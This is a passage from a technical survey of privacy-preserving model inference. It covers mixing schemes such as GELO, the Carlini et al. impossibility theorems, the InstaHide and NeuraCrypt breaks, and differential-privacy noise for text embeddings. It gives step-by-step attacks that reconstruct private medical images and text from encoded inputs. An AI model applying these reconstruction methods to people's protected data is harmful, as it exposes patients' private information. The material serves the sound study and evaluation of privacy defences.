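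GELO, the system that Belikov and Fedotov published in March 2026, avoids the problem by putting the secret on the other side of the input. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row for each token in a batch. A secret matrix $A$ mixes the rows, so each row that the server receives is a blend of many tokens:

$$U = AH, \qquad A^{-1}(UW) = A^{-1}AHW = HW$$

The weights stay as they are, so the server has no altered weights to compare with the public ones. GELO draws a new $A$ for every batch.

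The disadvantage is that a trusted party has to unmix the result after each multiplication, because the other steps in a layer don't work on blended rows. GELO gives this job to a confidential graphics processor, which is meant to keep its contents secret from its operator. This processor runs most of the model and sends only the largest multiplications in the attention layers to ordinary processors, whose memory the adversary can read in full.

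#### What one mixed batch reveals

Belikov and Fedotov found that mixing can still leak information. If $A$ is orthogonal, which makes it fast to undo, then

$$U^\top U = H^\top A^\top A H = H^\top H$$

so the adversary learns the exact statistical relations between the coordinates of the hidden states. They suggest either using a matrix $A$ that isn't orthogonal, which costs more to invert and can amplify rounding errors, or adding random "shield" rows to the batch. In their tests, about 5% of the rows were shields, up to ten times as long as a typical token's row.

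Standard methods for separating mixed signals recovered some vectors almost exactly from Llama 2 7B batches with shields of ordinary length and at least 256 rows. The best 5% of recovered vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more to the originals. With shields ten times as long, the cutoff for the best 5% fell below 0.28. Knowing some of the tokens in advance didn't help much with the rest, and a trained network also failed to unmix strongly shielded batches.

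These attacks all try to unmix the batch, but an adversary that holds the model may not need to. Mixing also preserves the set of all vectors you can make by adding and scaling the rows. Suppose two tokens have the states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In every blend of them, the third number is twice the first plus the second. The adversary can work out this rule from the two mixed rows it receives, then test candidate states from the public model against it. The state (1, 1, 0) breaks the rule, so it can't be in the batch.

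This suggests a version of vocabulary matching in which the adversary keeps the candidates whose states are linear combinations of the mixed batch's rows. Neither shields nor a non-orthogonal $A$ would prevent this, because the real states would still be linear combinations of those rows. The attack requires the batch, including shields, to have fewer rows than each state has numbers. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers in each state, and GELO had its lowest overhead with 256 or 512 rows.

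The test might fail in practice. Because hidden states lie mostly in a small part of the available space, many wrong candidates would nearly fit, and rounding errors could hide the difference. Long shield rows make those errors larger. But if the test worked, changing the secrets for every batch wouldn't stop it, because it uses only one batch. The confidential processor could block the test by adding rows to each batch until it had as many rows as each state has numbers, but this would be considerably slower.

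For most batch sizes in a small benchmark, GELO took about 20% to 30% longer than sending unprotected data to the second processor. An early prototype of the full system was 5.5 times slower than running the model on one machine, mainly because it moved so much data. In one short test, it sent 4 gigabytes of mixed states to the ordinary processors and received 12 gigabytes back. A clinic that wanted to keep $A$ on its own computers would have to send that traffic over the internet.

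## What any useful encoding must reveal

Each attack so far has exploited a particular weakness that a designer can hope to repair, such as shifts that lie in a few directions or a secret that the software uses twice. Carlini and colleagues proved that, whatever the repair, a useful encoding lets an adversary tell some inputs apart, even inputs with the same label.

Their setting is training. A hospital wants an outside company to train a classifier on its scans, so it publishes an altered copy of them. An instance encoding $E$ is the function that alters the scans, separately from their labels. It may use randomness, and it may blend several scans into one. The company trains a classifier $h$ on the result. If $c(x)$ is the correct label of scan $x$, the classifier's error on encoded inputs is

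$$\varepsilon = \Pr[h(E(x)) \neq c(x)]$$

for a fresh, randomly chosen scan.

The theorems use a harder version of the indistinguishability game, in which the adversary's two candidates must have the same label, so reading the label doesn't help. The proofs measure success by a gap $g$, the difference between how often the adversary names the first candidate when the first is correct and how often it does so when the second is correct. Blind guessing has a gap of 0, and an adversary that never errs has a gap of 1. The chance of a correct guess is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{g}{2}$.

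### One changed record

Theorem 1 covers any encoding of a whole dataset. Suppose the learner is at least 51% accurate on some yes-or-no task, and also on the same task with the answers reversed, except with probability $\delta$. Then there are two sets of $n$ records that differ in a single record and follow the same labelling rule, and the adversary can tell their encodings apart with

$$g \ge \frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n}$$

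The proof goes through four ways of building a dataset. Take two questions about a scan, whether it shows a mass and whether the patient is over 60:

1. Use all scans, labelled "yes" if there is a mass.
2. Use only scans for which both questions have the same answer, labelled with that answer.
3. Use only scans for which the answers differ, labelled by age.
4. Use all scans, labelled "yes" if there is no mass.

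A model trained on dataset 1 mostly agrees with the mass rule, and one trained on dataset 4 mostly contradicts it. An adversary can therefore train a model on the encoded data, test it on 1,000 scans of its own and tell datasets 1 and 4 apart with a gap of at least $0.99 - 2\delta$. Each dataset shares a labelling rule with the next, since datasets 1 and 2 both fit "mass", 2 and 3 both fit "over 60", and 3 and 4 both fit "no mass". At least one of the three steps between neighbouring datasets must account for at least a third of the gap. Replacing the $n$ records one at a time splits that step into $n$ smaller ones, at least one of which accounts for at least $1/n$ of that step's share.

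For 10,000 scans, the guaranteed gap is about 0.003%, which would matter little to a patient. Cryptographers still count it as a failure because they want an adversary's advantage to shrink much faster than $1/n$. The theorem also applies only if there is more than one possible labelling rule. If everyone already knew the rule, the learner could ignore the data and the hospital could publish nothing.

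### Many tasks

Theorem 2 gives a much larger gap from a single encoded input, provided that the same encoding works for many tasks. Let $F(x)$ be the list of correct answers to $m$ yes-or-no tasks for the input $x$, and let $G(z)$ be the list that the trained classifiers give for the encoded input $z$. The tasks must be varied enough that, whatever list of answers you write down, 99% of random inputs differ from it on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks. Then

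$$g \ge 0.99 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

If the tasks are independent and each splits the inputs evenly, two random inputs get different answers on about half of them, so $\gamma$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}$ as the number of tasks grows. With a 5% error rate, the gap is then close to 0.89.

The adversary computes $G(z)$ and checks which candidate's list of answers it resembles. If the classifiers are usually right, $G(z)$ is close to the list for the encoded input and far from the list for an unrelated one. Since the classifiers' average error is $\varepsilon$, they can miss a fraction $\gamma$ or more of the tasks on at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the inputs.

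Suppose two scans have different answers on 10 of 20 tasks, and the classifiers are right 90% of the time. The classifiers' answers, $G(z)$, should then match the true scan's on about 18 tasks and the other scan's on about 10 (9 of the tasks where the scans agree and 1 of those where they differ). An adversary who picks the scan with more matches is right about 99.8% of the time, averaged over random pairs of scans and assuming that the classifiers' mistakes are independent. If the classifiers were right only 60% of the time, the adversary would still be right about 74% of the time with 20 tasks and about 98% with 200.

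The theorem's guarantee is lower because it allows for mistakes that cluster on certain inputs. For 20 tasks, $\gamma$ is 0.25, so at 90% accuracy the theorem guarantees a gap of only 0.59, or a correct guess about 79% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it guarantees nothing. Real questions also overlap. For example, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together, so an adversary would need more questions to get the same result.

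### A single task

Theorem 2 need not apply to an encoding that serves only one task. In the extreme case, $E$ replaces each malignant scan with the word "malignant" and each benign scan with the word "benign". This encoding is perfectly accurate and reveals nothing that distinguishes one malignant scan from another. But the hospital would have to classify every scan correctly before encoding it, so it would not need the company.

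Carlini and colleagues show that anything close to this ideal has the same problem. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of the time on encoded malignant scans, and the encoding makes all malignant scans look alike. Then the classifier must be right about 80% of the time on each malignant scan, including the ones that puzzle radiologists. Anyone could encode a puzzling scan 101 times with fresh randomness and take a majority vote, which would be right nearly every time. For most medical tasks, nobody has a classifier that good, so the encoding must treat some malignant scans differently from others, and an adversary can use the difference. They conclude that if nobody can learn a task to more than 95% accuracy, no encoding that is private in this sense can support much more than 50% accuracy on encoded inputs.

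### From training to inference

The clinic sends one note or scan at a time to a finished model rather than publishing a training set, so not all of the argument applies.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the clinic. The theorem's adversary trains a model on a whole released dataset and looks at which labelling rule the model learned, but the clinic releases neither a dataset nor labels.

The attack in Theorem 2 carries over to language models and becomes easier. In the training version, the adversary has to encode its own examples and train a classifier for every task. A language model can already do thousands of tasks, so the operator only has to change the question. The operator also doesn't need to know the correct answers for its two candidate notes, because it can run the model on both in plain text. The relevant error is therefore how often the transform changes the model's answer, and preserving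 the model's mistakes helps the operator as much as preserving its correct answers. The attack still assumes that the model answers the operator's questions about a protected note roughly as well as it answers the clinic's.

Carlini and colleagues also note that in any protocol where the user sends one message and then drops out, whoever receives the message can reuse it. In their example, a company that has one hospital's encoded data can combine it with its own datasets and train as many models as it likes. An operator can likewise store $z$ and run it again later with another question.

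A transform therefore reveals at least every answer the operator can get from it. For a single-purpose classifier, this may be one label, which the operator learns by running the model. For a general-purpose model, it is most of what anyone would want to know about the note. Twenty correct, independent yes-or-no answers would pick out one note from about a million.

The original theorems didn't allow the encoding to use a secret key. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) observe in *NeuraCrypt is not private* that the attacks still work on keyed encodings if the adversary can get its own inputs encoded under the same key. An operator who runs the ordinary public model at inference doesn't even need those encodings, because the model has to work on $z$ without the key. A key can help when it also scrambles the weights and the reply, as in AloePri. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because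 only the client gets accurate results.

A single-purpose classifier also gives the clinic some protection, because the operator would have to train its own classifiers for other tasks. But a transform that hid everything except the label would have to classify the scans itself, leaving little for the server to compute.

The theorems concern an adversary choosing between two candidate inputs. They don't show that an adversary can rebuild an input it has never seen, and Carlini and colleagues say the theorems don't rule out protection against reconstruction. Two well-known schemes tried to provide that protection, and both failed.

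### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, wanted hospitals to be able to train a model together without showing one another their images. In the stronger version of their method, each encoding combines two private pictures with several public ones from a large collection such as ImageNet. The method has two steps:

1. Average $k$ pictures, usually four to six, using random weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1.
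2. Flip the sign of each pixel at random, having first scaled the pixels so that they run from negative to positive.

If $\sigma$ is the random pattern of signs, the result is

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each encoding uses new weights, new partners and new signs, which Huang and colleagues compared to a one-time key. With $k=6$, a classifier trained on encoded CIFAR-10 photographs was about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for ordinary training.

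InstaHide's designers argued that an attacker would have to try every combination of public pictures, which comes to about $10^{14}$ combinations for $k=4$. They also proved that a related search problem is hard for the worst possible choice of pictures. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that the problem can be hard for some dataset without being hard for photographs.

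He also pointed out that the sign flips achieve very little. A pixel of −0.6 becomes 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, so the flip hides only the sign, and the result reveals exactly as much as publishing 0.6 would. The flipped picture looks like static, but its absolute values still show a recognisable cat.

Huang and colleagues released a public test, the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020). It had 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures, each encoding mixing two private pictures with four public ones. There were many encodings of each picture because the method makes new ones for every pass through the training data. Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable copies of all 100 pictures as follows:

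1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the sign flips.
2. Train a neural network on other pictures to judge whether two encodings share a private source. It was right 91% of the time.
3. Run it on all pairs of encodings and group the ones that seem to share a source. A second network, which compares an encoding with four members of a group, was right 96% of the time. Each encoding ends up in two groups, one for each of its private pictures.
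4. Read the mixing weights from the published labels, which InstaHide blends in the same proportions.
5. Solve for the pictures.

The last step is mostly school algebra. Suppose pictures A and B have unknown brightness $a$ and $b$ at some pixel, and two encodings give $0.4a + 0.2b = 0.28$ and $0.2a + 0.4b = 0.26$. Then $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$. The challenge supplies 5,000 such equations for 100 unknowns at each pixel. Written for all pixels together, they are

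$$|MA + N| = |B|$$

where $M$ holds the weights, $A$ the private pictures, $B$ the encodings and $N$ the contribution of the public pictures, which the attacker doesn't know. The attack treats $N$ as random noise and searches for the $A$ that leaves as little of it as possible. Mixing in more public pictures makes this easier, because the sum of many unrelated pictures behaves more like random noise.

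On the challenge's leaderboard, the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.90 with the closer of the two private pictures. The attack took two hours on a GPU and two on a CPU, after ten hours of preparation, and Carlini put the cost at under $20. A separate attack exploited a weak random-number generator in the published software, a bug the designers could fix.

Sanjeev Arora, the senior designer, replied that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a widely used cipher. Carlini called this moving the goalposts. A version of the InstaHide paper that already cites the attack disclaims RSA's level of security and says that its security analysis may need revision. Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place in its 2020 prize a month after the attack appeared, even though the designers had told the committee about the attack.

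The designers had a stronger reply for inference, arguing that a user who sends a single encoding of a picture gives the attacker nothing to cluster. But by default, InstaHide averages the model's predictions over several encodings of each test picture, about ten in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the attacker would get a small cluster for each picture.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked single encodings. They used a network to guess the missing signs, then searched for the public pictures in the mixture and subtracted them. With three public pictures in each encoding, they identified all three in 69 of 100 cases, and the recovered private picture was then nearly perfect. This attacker had the exact collection of 9,900 public pictures, which is a strong assumption. A user could keep the mixing pictures secret, but would then be relying on a secret key, which InstaHide wasn't designed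 to do.

*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training pictures, easily defeats the original clustering attack. The paper then presents a new attack that recovers private pictures even when augmentation is used.

### NeuraCrypt

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network with secret weights as the encoder. A hospital draws the weights at random and never trains them. The network cuts each chest X-ray into 256 square patches, turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, adds a random code for the patch's position and shuffles the patches. The shuffle is new for each X-ray, but the weights and position codes stay the same. The hospital then publishes the encoded X-rays with their diagnoses.

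Other people could train good models on the encoded X-rays. Yala and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Across five diagnoses, models trained on encoded X-rays had an average AUC of 80% on one hospital's data and 79% on another's, compared with 80% and 77% for models trained on ordinary X-rays.

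NeuraCrypt approximates an ideal scheme that Yala and colleagues proved perfectly private. The ideal scheme uses a secret random rearrangement of all possible images to swap each image for another with the same label, so an adversary learns only the labels. To run it, a hospital would need to know the label of every possible image. The researchers acknowledged that the proof didn't cover the real network, so they tested the network by attacking it. In their main attack, they tried to copy the secret network by training another network to produce outputs statistically similar to the published ones. This worked on a simple linear encoder, but on NeuraCrypt the error was more than four times that of always predicting the average output.

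Carlini and colleagues got much further a few months later, with an attacker who had the original X-rays and their encodings but didn't know which belonged together. They started from a weak signal and strengthened it:

1. Train a network to judge whether an original patch and an encoded patch match, using random encoders of the attacker's own. It reached at most 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.
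2. Combine the scores of all the patches to compare whole images, and pair up originals and encodings. At first only a few percent of the pairs are right.
3. Work out how NeuraCrypt shuffled each image. Encoded patches from the same position resemble one another, because they share a position code.
4. Match the images again with their patches in order, and repeat until the pairs are right.
5. Train a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs.

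The attack correctly paired all 14,643 X-rays in the designers' challenge in under six hours on one machine. Losing a copy of the network is more serious, since the copy exposes anything the hospital later encodes with the same weights. One image gives about half a million known outputs and the network has roughly 30 million parameters, so about 60 paired images are enough to copy it.

Yala and colleagues replied that an attacker who already has every original X-ray has no reason to attack. Their main challenge, in which the attacker has the encoded X-rays and similar public ones, but not the originals, remained unsolved. They also said nobody had proved that neural networks can't work as encoders.

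Carlini and colleagues replied that a cipher has to withstand attackers who know some of the originals, and that patients can get copies of their own scans. They also constructed an encoding that publishes the raw image next to a random code and still passes the unsolved challenge, because the attacker's only task in the challenge is to imitate the encoder. The designers said this was incorrect because recovering the raw data would also count as a solution.

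Carlini and colleagues have the better argument about the ideal scheme. A hospital that could run it could build a classifier from just one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. Encoding each under thousands of fresh keys would turn the pair into thousands of varied X-rays with known labels. A model trained on those could classify any new X-ray by majority vote over many encodings, with accuracy as close to 100% as desired. So building the ideal encoder is at least as hard as solving the diagnosis problem from two examples. This removes the reason for thinking that NeuraCrypt was close to a perfect encoder, though it doesn't prove that every neural encoder is insecure.

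Carlini and colleagues conceded that they couldn't break NeuraCrypt from encoded images alone, and that a hospital could safely use it for now if attackers had nothing else. They worried that a hospital can't take back a published dataset, so an attack found ten years later would still expose its patients. A clinic has the same problem if its operator archives protected inputs.

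## Adding noise with a measurable guarantee

A designer who doesn't want to bet on future attacks failing can add random noise to the input and prove a limit on what anyone could learn from the result. The standard form of this guarantee is local differential privacy. A transform $T$ provides it, with parameter $\epsilon$, if for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of outputs

$$\Pr[T(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[T(x') \in S]$$

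At $\epsilon = 0$, every input gives the same distribution of outputs, so $z$ reveals nothing about the input. At $\epsilon = 1$, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for another. This limit holds even if the adversary has $T$, the model and unlimited computing power, as long as it doesn't know the noise drawn for this input. No later processing of $z$ can weaken the limit, so it still holds if an operator archives the clinic's notes and attacks them ten years later.

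The simplest method adds noise from the Laplace distribution. If a number can vary by $\Delta$, the noise needs a scale of $\Delta/\epsilon$. Protecting a patient's age, between 0 and 100, at $\epsilon = 1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 141 years. A health agency that collects noisy ages from 10,000 patients can still estimate their average age to within a year or two, because the errors mostly cancel. The clinic asks about one patient at a time, so it has no other patients' errors to cancel the noise.

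Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues conclude in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (NeurIPS 2023) that ordinary local differential privacy can't give both good privacy and good accuracy here, for the same reason that a useful transform fails the indistinguishability game.

### The floor on epsilon

A short calculation shows how large $\epsilon$ has to be. Suppose the clinic's model labels protected scans as malignant or benign, and is right with probability at least $a$ on each kind. Let $S$ be the set of protected inputs that the model labels malignant. A malignant scan lands in $S$ with probability at least $a$, and a benign one with probability at most $1-a$. The definition then requires $a \le e^{\epsilon}(1-a)$, so

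$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The floor is 2.2 for 90% accuracy and 4.6 for 99%. No choice of noise or training method can get below these floors, because they depend only on the model's accuracy.

An $\epsilon$ of 4.6 lets the operator's odds on any fact change by a factor of up to 99. If the operator thought there was a 1% chance that the patient had HIV, the protected scan could raise that to 50%. If it started with no idea of the patient's sex, it could become 99% sure. A good transform might use all the leakage that $\epsilon$ allows on the diagnosis and reveal nothing about HIV or sex, but the clinic can't tell from $\epsilon$ whether it does.

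The same $\epsilon$ protects much better against reconstruction. If a million notes were equally likely beforehand, the operator's chance of guessing the right one would be at most about one in 10,000.

Unfortunately, the floor rises with the number of answers the model has to tell apart. For $k$ equally common classes it is

$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{a(k-1)}{1-a}$$

Suppose a language model must answer 20 independent yes-or-no questions about a note and get all of them right 90% of the time. There are $2^{20}$ possible sets of answers, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 16.1. This makes the allowed factor over nine million, which is too weak a guarantee to stop the operator from picking the right note out of a million.

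### Guarantees that weaken with distance

Metric privacy relaxes the definition by letting the limit grow with the distance $d$ between two inputs:

$$\Pr[T(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon\, d(x,x')}\, \Pr[T(x') \in S]$$

Adding noise suits locations well, since an app can hide which street you are on and still tell you the weather in your city. For text, *BeamClean* describes a 2020 method that converts each word to a vector, adds noise and replaces the word with the one whose vector is nearest to the result.

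This protects a sensitive detail only if neighbouring inputs differ in it. The method might turn "insulin" into "metformin", another diabetes drug, which hides the prescription but still reveals the diabetes. When neighbours do differ in the detail, the noise hides it from the model too. "Benign" and "malignant" appear in similar sentences and probably have similar vectors, so noise that hides which one the clinic wrote would also ruin the summary. *NOIR* (2026), which applies metric privacy to programming prompts, describes the same problem in code, where changing one token can change what a program does.

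Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) argue in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* that distances inside a neural network also often have no clear interpretation, so the privacy they imply must again be tested by experiment.

Singh and colleagues use a related definition for pictures. The original inequality has to hold only for pairs of inputs within a distance $R$ of each other, as measured by a separate network that places similar pictures close together. Their method, propose-test-release, sets the noise for each picture:

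1. Propose a limit $\Delta$ on how fast the obfuscator's output can change as its input changes. They use the average over the training pictures plus three standard deviations.
2. Find the largest neighbourhood of the user's picture in which the obfuscator respects this limit. Halve its radius and add noise to the result, so that the next decision doesn't leak much about the picture.
3. If the noisy radius is too small, send nothing.
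4. Otherwise, send the obfuscated picture with Laplace noise of scale $\Delta/\epsilon$.

They prove that the result meets the definition with parameter $2\epsilon$ and a small failure probability. Their adversary knows every network involved and can query them without limit. The table gives accuracy for the combination of training methods that did best overall.

| Pictures | Guessing | No noise | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=5$ | $\epsilon=10$ |
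|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.0% | 92.1% | 51.4% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Clothing | 10.0% | 70.6% | 37.1% | 55.4% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Faces | 50.2% | 71.2% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

An ordinary guarantee with a parameter of 2 would cap accuracy on ten digits at about 45%. Singh and colleagues get 51.4% at $\epsilon = 1$ because their definition doesn't cover pictures more than $R$ apart. The user must choose $R$, and Singh and colleagues found that if it is very large, a picture can change so much within that distance that its correct label changes too.

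The check took 2 to 3.5 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor, and the time grew exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Unusual pictures may fail the check and get no answer. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the classifier would probably misclassify them anyway, but a clinic may most want a second opinion on its unusual scans.

### Limits on reconstruction error

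Some designers try only to prove that nobody can rebuild the input accurately, rather than to hide every fact about it. Statisticians have long had formulas for the smallest possible error in any estimate from noisy data, and several teams have applied them to obfuscated features.

In *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, researchers at Meta used inequalities from 1950 and 1951. Suppose the device adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its features. Changing the picture by $u$ would change the noiseless features by $v$. Then any estimate $\hat{x}_k$ of pixel $k$ that is right on average satisfies

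$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}_k) \ge \frac{u_k^2}{\exp(\lVert v \rVert^2/\sigma^2) - 1}$$

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If brightening a pixel by 0.1 moves the features by $0.5\sigma$, the estimate has a standard deviation of at least 0.19. If it moves them by $2\sigma$, the minimum falls to 0.014, an error too small to see. The Meta team searched for the changes $u$ that gave the strongest bounds.

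| Pictures and model | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | What the bounds guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 97.9% | 95.1% | Visible damage, but rounding pixels to black or white removes much of it |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 50% | Nearly enough to rule out decent reconstructions |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | Practically nothing |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 64% | 54% | Practically nothing |

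The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small, but that is hard to accept for the 20 points lost on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the bounds don't rule out reconstructions that look identical to the originals. Such reconstructions may not be possible, but the user has no guarantee against them. ResNet-18 had 25,088 features for pictures of 24,843 numbers, enough to hold the whole picture. The team suggests sending fewer features and using the bounds only as a supplement.

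The bound applies only to estimates that are right on average. This is a severe restriction, because the bound then doesn't cover attackers who use outside knowledge. An attacker with a diffusion model of chest scans biases every estimate towards a plausible scan, so the bound doesn't apply to the strongest attacks on images.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, removed this restriction. Their adversary knows everything about the encoder except the noise, and can use any knowledge of what the data look like. For any attack, averaged over the data,

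$$\text{mean squared error} \ge \frac{1}{F + P}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information per input number, which measures how strongly the noisy features respond to small changes in the input. $P$ measures how much the adversary knows before seeing the features. The older formula, for attacks whose guesses are right on average, includes $F$ but not $P$.

They tested the bound on artificial data in which each number came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, which makes $P = 400$. Suppose the noise is strong enough that $F = 100$. The older formula would then give a minimum error of 0.01, which is wrong because an adversary could ignore the features, always guess the average and get an error of 0.0025. The new bound gives a minimum of 0.002, which is correct and shows that the features have helped the adversary only a little.

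For real pictures, nobody knows $P$ exactly. Maeng and colleagues estimate it from samples and warn that an estimate that is too low makes the bound false. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline in such cases. They leave attribute inference to future work.

Hwang and colleagues improved the bound in August 2026 by treating each direction in the input separately. Suppose an input has two coordinates, and without the features an adversary would have an average squared error of 1 on each. The encoder reveals the first coordinate almost exactly ($F = 100$) and nothing about the second ($F = 0$). The 2023 bound averages the information first and gives $1/(50 + 1) \approx 0.02$, as if the adversary could recover nearly everything. The new bound averages the errors instead:

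$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{101} + \tfrac{1}{1}\right) \approx 0.50$$

This version can also cover encoders that add no noise, as long as they discard the same directions for every input. If the discarded directions vary from one scan to the next, the bound can fall to zero. Hwang and colleagues extended the bound to other measures of similarity, including LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare pictures more like people do. They tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

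As with PSNR and SSIM, a large error doesn't prove that the content is hidden, because a reconstruction could blur the ribs and still show a tumour sharply. The two Fisher-information bounds are also averages over the data, so they guarantee nothing about a particular patient's scan.

### Noise on every token

Text systems usually add noise to each token separately and report $\epsilon$ for one token. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy methods for medical question answering, gives the standard rule that the total for $T$ tokens is at most $T\epsilon$. The reported $\epsilon$ applies to two notes that differ in one token, but notes from different patients differ in most of their tokens. For 500-token notes at $\epsilon = 1$ per token, the total may therefore be close to 500.

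Small published values of $\epsilon$ can therefore be misleading. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) suggests an $\epsilon$ between 4 and 6 as a good balance. If that range applies to each character, as the title implies, the total for the eight letters of "diabetes" is 32 to 48.

Some systems that rewrite whole texts use much larger values of $\epsilon$. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested several at $\epsilon$ from 250 to 2,500. Even the lowest of these allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{108}$, which is no practical limit. The paper also measured how easily the outputs could be told apart in practice, and this predicted both usefulness and the leakage of gender better than the official $\epsilon$ did. Methods that alter one token at a time had smaller official values than the others but larger measured ones. A clinic therefore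 can't choose between two products by comparing their official $\epsilon$.

Another problem with adding noise to embedding vectors is that they have many dimensions. Suppose all the other rows of the embedding table are at distance $D$ from the right one, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of $D/10$. In 5,120 dimensions, the noise vector is then about seven times as long as $D$. But its component towards any particular wrong row is typically only about $D/10$, and the nearest-neighbour lookup picks that row only if the component exceeds $D/2$. Even with 248,320 rows, the lookup fails for at most about 7% of tokens. So it still recovers nearly all the text from vectors that are mostly noise, and the model has to work with the same vectors.

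Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025) tested plain Gaussian noise on Llama 3.2 1B in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*. At every $\epsilon$ below 42, the noise lowered the model's benchmark scores by about 20 points. Above 42, the scores began to recover, but the lookup correctly identified almost every token.

The lookup isn't even the best attack, because it treats each token in isolation. BeamClean also uses the fact that notes are written in ordinary language. Suppose the vector after "type 2" fits "diapers" twice as well as "diabetes". A language model considers "diabetes" thousands of times likelier there, so the adversary chooses "diabetes". The attack works through the text from left to right:

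1. Estimate the size of the noise from the vectors and the best partial texts so far.
2. Extend each partial text with every token in the vocabulary. Multiply its score by how well the token fits the noisy vector and by how likely a language model thinks the token is at that point.
3. Keep the highest-scoring partial texts (20 in the main test) and move on to the next vector.

| Noise and target | $\epsilon$ | Recovered by lookup | Recovered by BeamClean |
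|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, all tokens | 15 | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| Laplace, all tokens | 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
| Laplace, personal information | 8.5 | 1.9% | 60.0% |
| Laplace, GPT-2 vectors read with Llama | about 9.6 | 17% | 77% |

BeamClean's adversary has less information than the clinic's operator. It sees only the noisy vectors and the embedding table, not the rest of the model, and doesn't know how the noise was made. But the GPT-2 test made the task easier by limiting the vocabulary to tokens that appear in the test texts. The attack also takes a lot of computation, and an early mistake can cause later ones.

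None of this breaks the mathematical guarantee. At $\epsilon = 8.5$, the guarantee allows a vector to be about 4,900 times more likely for one token than for another, which is enough for an adversary to exploit. The Gaussian figure of 15 isn't really a guarantee, because the formula BeamClean uses has been proved only for $\epsilon$ below 1.

Yoon and colleagues found that Laplace noise protected text better than Gaussian noise at the same $\epsilon$. This may be partly because the standard formulas require much more Laplace noise than Gaussian noise for long vectors at a given $\epsilon$.

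### Stained Glass Transform

*BeamClean*, written at Protopia AI, argues for learned noise that depends on the input, which is what the company makes. Roberts and colleagues, also at Protopia AI, describe the company's version, Stained Glass Transform. Like the transform by Roopa and Roopa, it adds a learned shift $\mu$ and random noise of learned strength $\sigma$ to each token's vector, but the noise stays on when the system is in use. A network computes both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the whole text.

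Training preserves the model's output and reduces the mutual information between plain and protected vectors, a quantity that Cloak also uses for images. Two more terms push each protected vector towards a right angle with the plain one and keep its length typical. The table shows the results for large models, and its last column gives an upper bound on the adversary's chance of reconstruction.

| Model | Change in benchmark scores | Tokens the lookup missed | Estimated mutual information | Calculated ceiling |
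|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.38 points | 98.2% | 0.26 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | −0.46 points | 97.4% | 0.28 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.29 points | 95.0% | 0.23 | 3.0% |

The ceiling comes from a theorem known as PAC privacy. If blind guessing succeeds with probability $p_0$ and the mutual information is $I$, the adversary's success rate $p$ must satisfy

$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le I$$

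With $p_0 = 1/128{,}256$, one over the size of Llama's vocabulary, and $I = 0.26$, this gives 3.5%.

However, Roberts and colleagues estimated $I$ for one coordinate of the vector at a time, and they say the ceiling applies to individual coordinates. Identifying one token among 128,256 takes $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$ units of information. If each coordinate independently carried 0.26 units, 46 coordinates would be enough, and these vectors have thousands.

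Their smaller experiments on Llama 3.2 1B show that the ceiling is a poor indicator of whether someone can read the text. They compared versions of the model trained with different goals, using one dataset for the estimates and another, made up of prompts containing personal information, for the last column.

| Training goal | Estimated mutual information | Calculated ceiling | Personal information recovered by lookup |
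|---|---|---|---|
| Low mutual information only | 1.48 | 16.4% | 97.6% |
| Right angles only | 6 billion | 100% | 1.6% |
| All the terms together | 1.11 | 12.7% | 47.0% |

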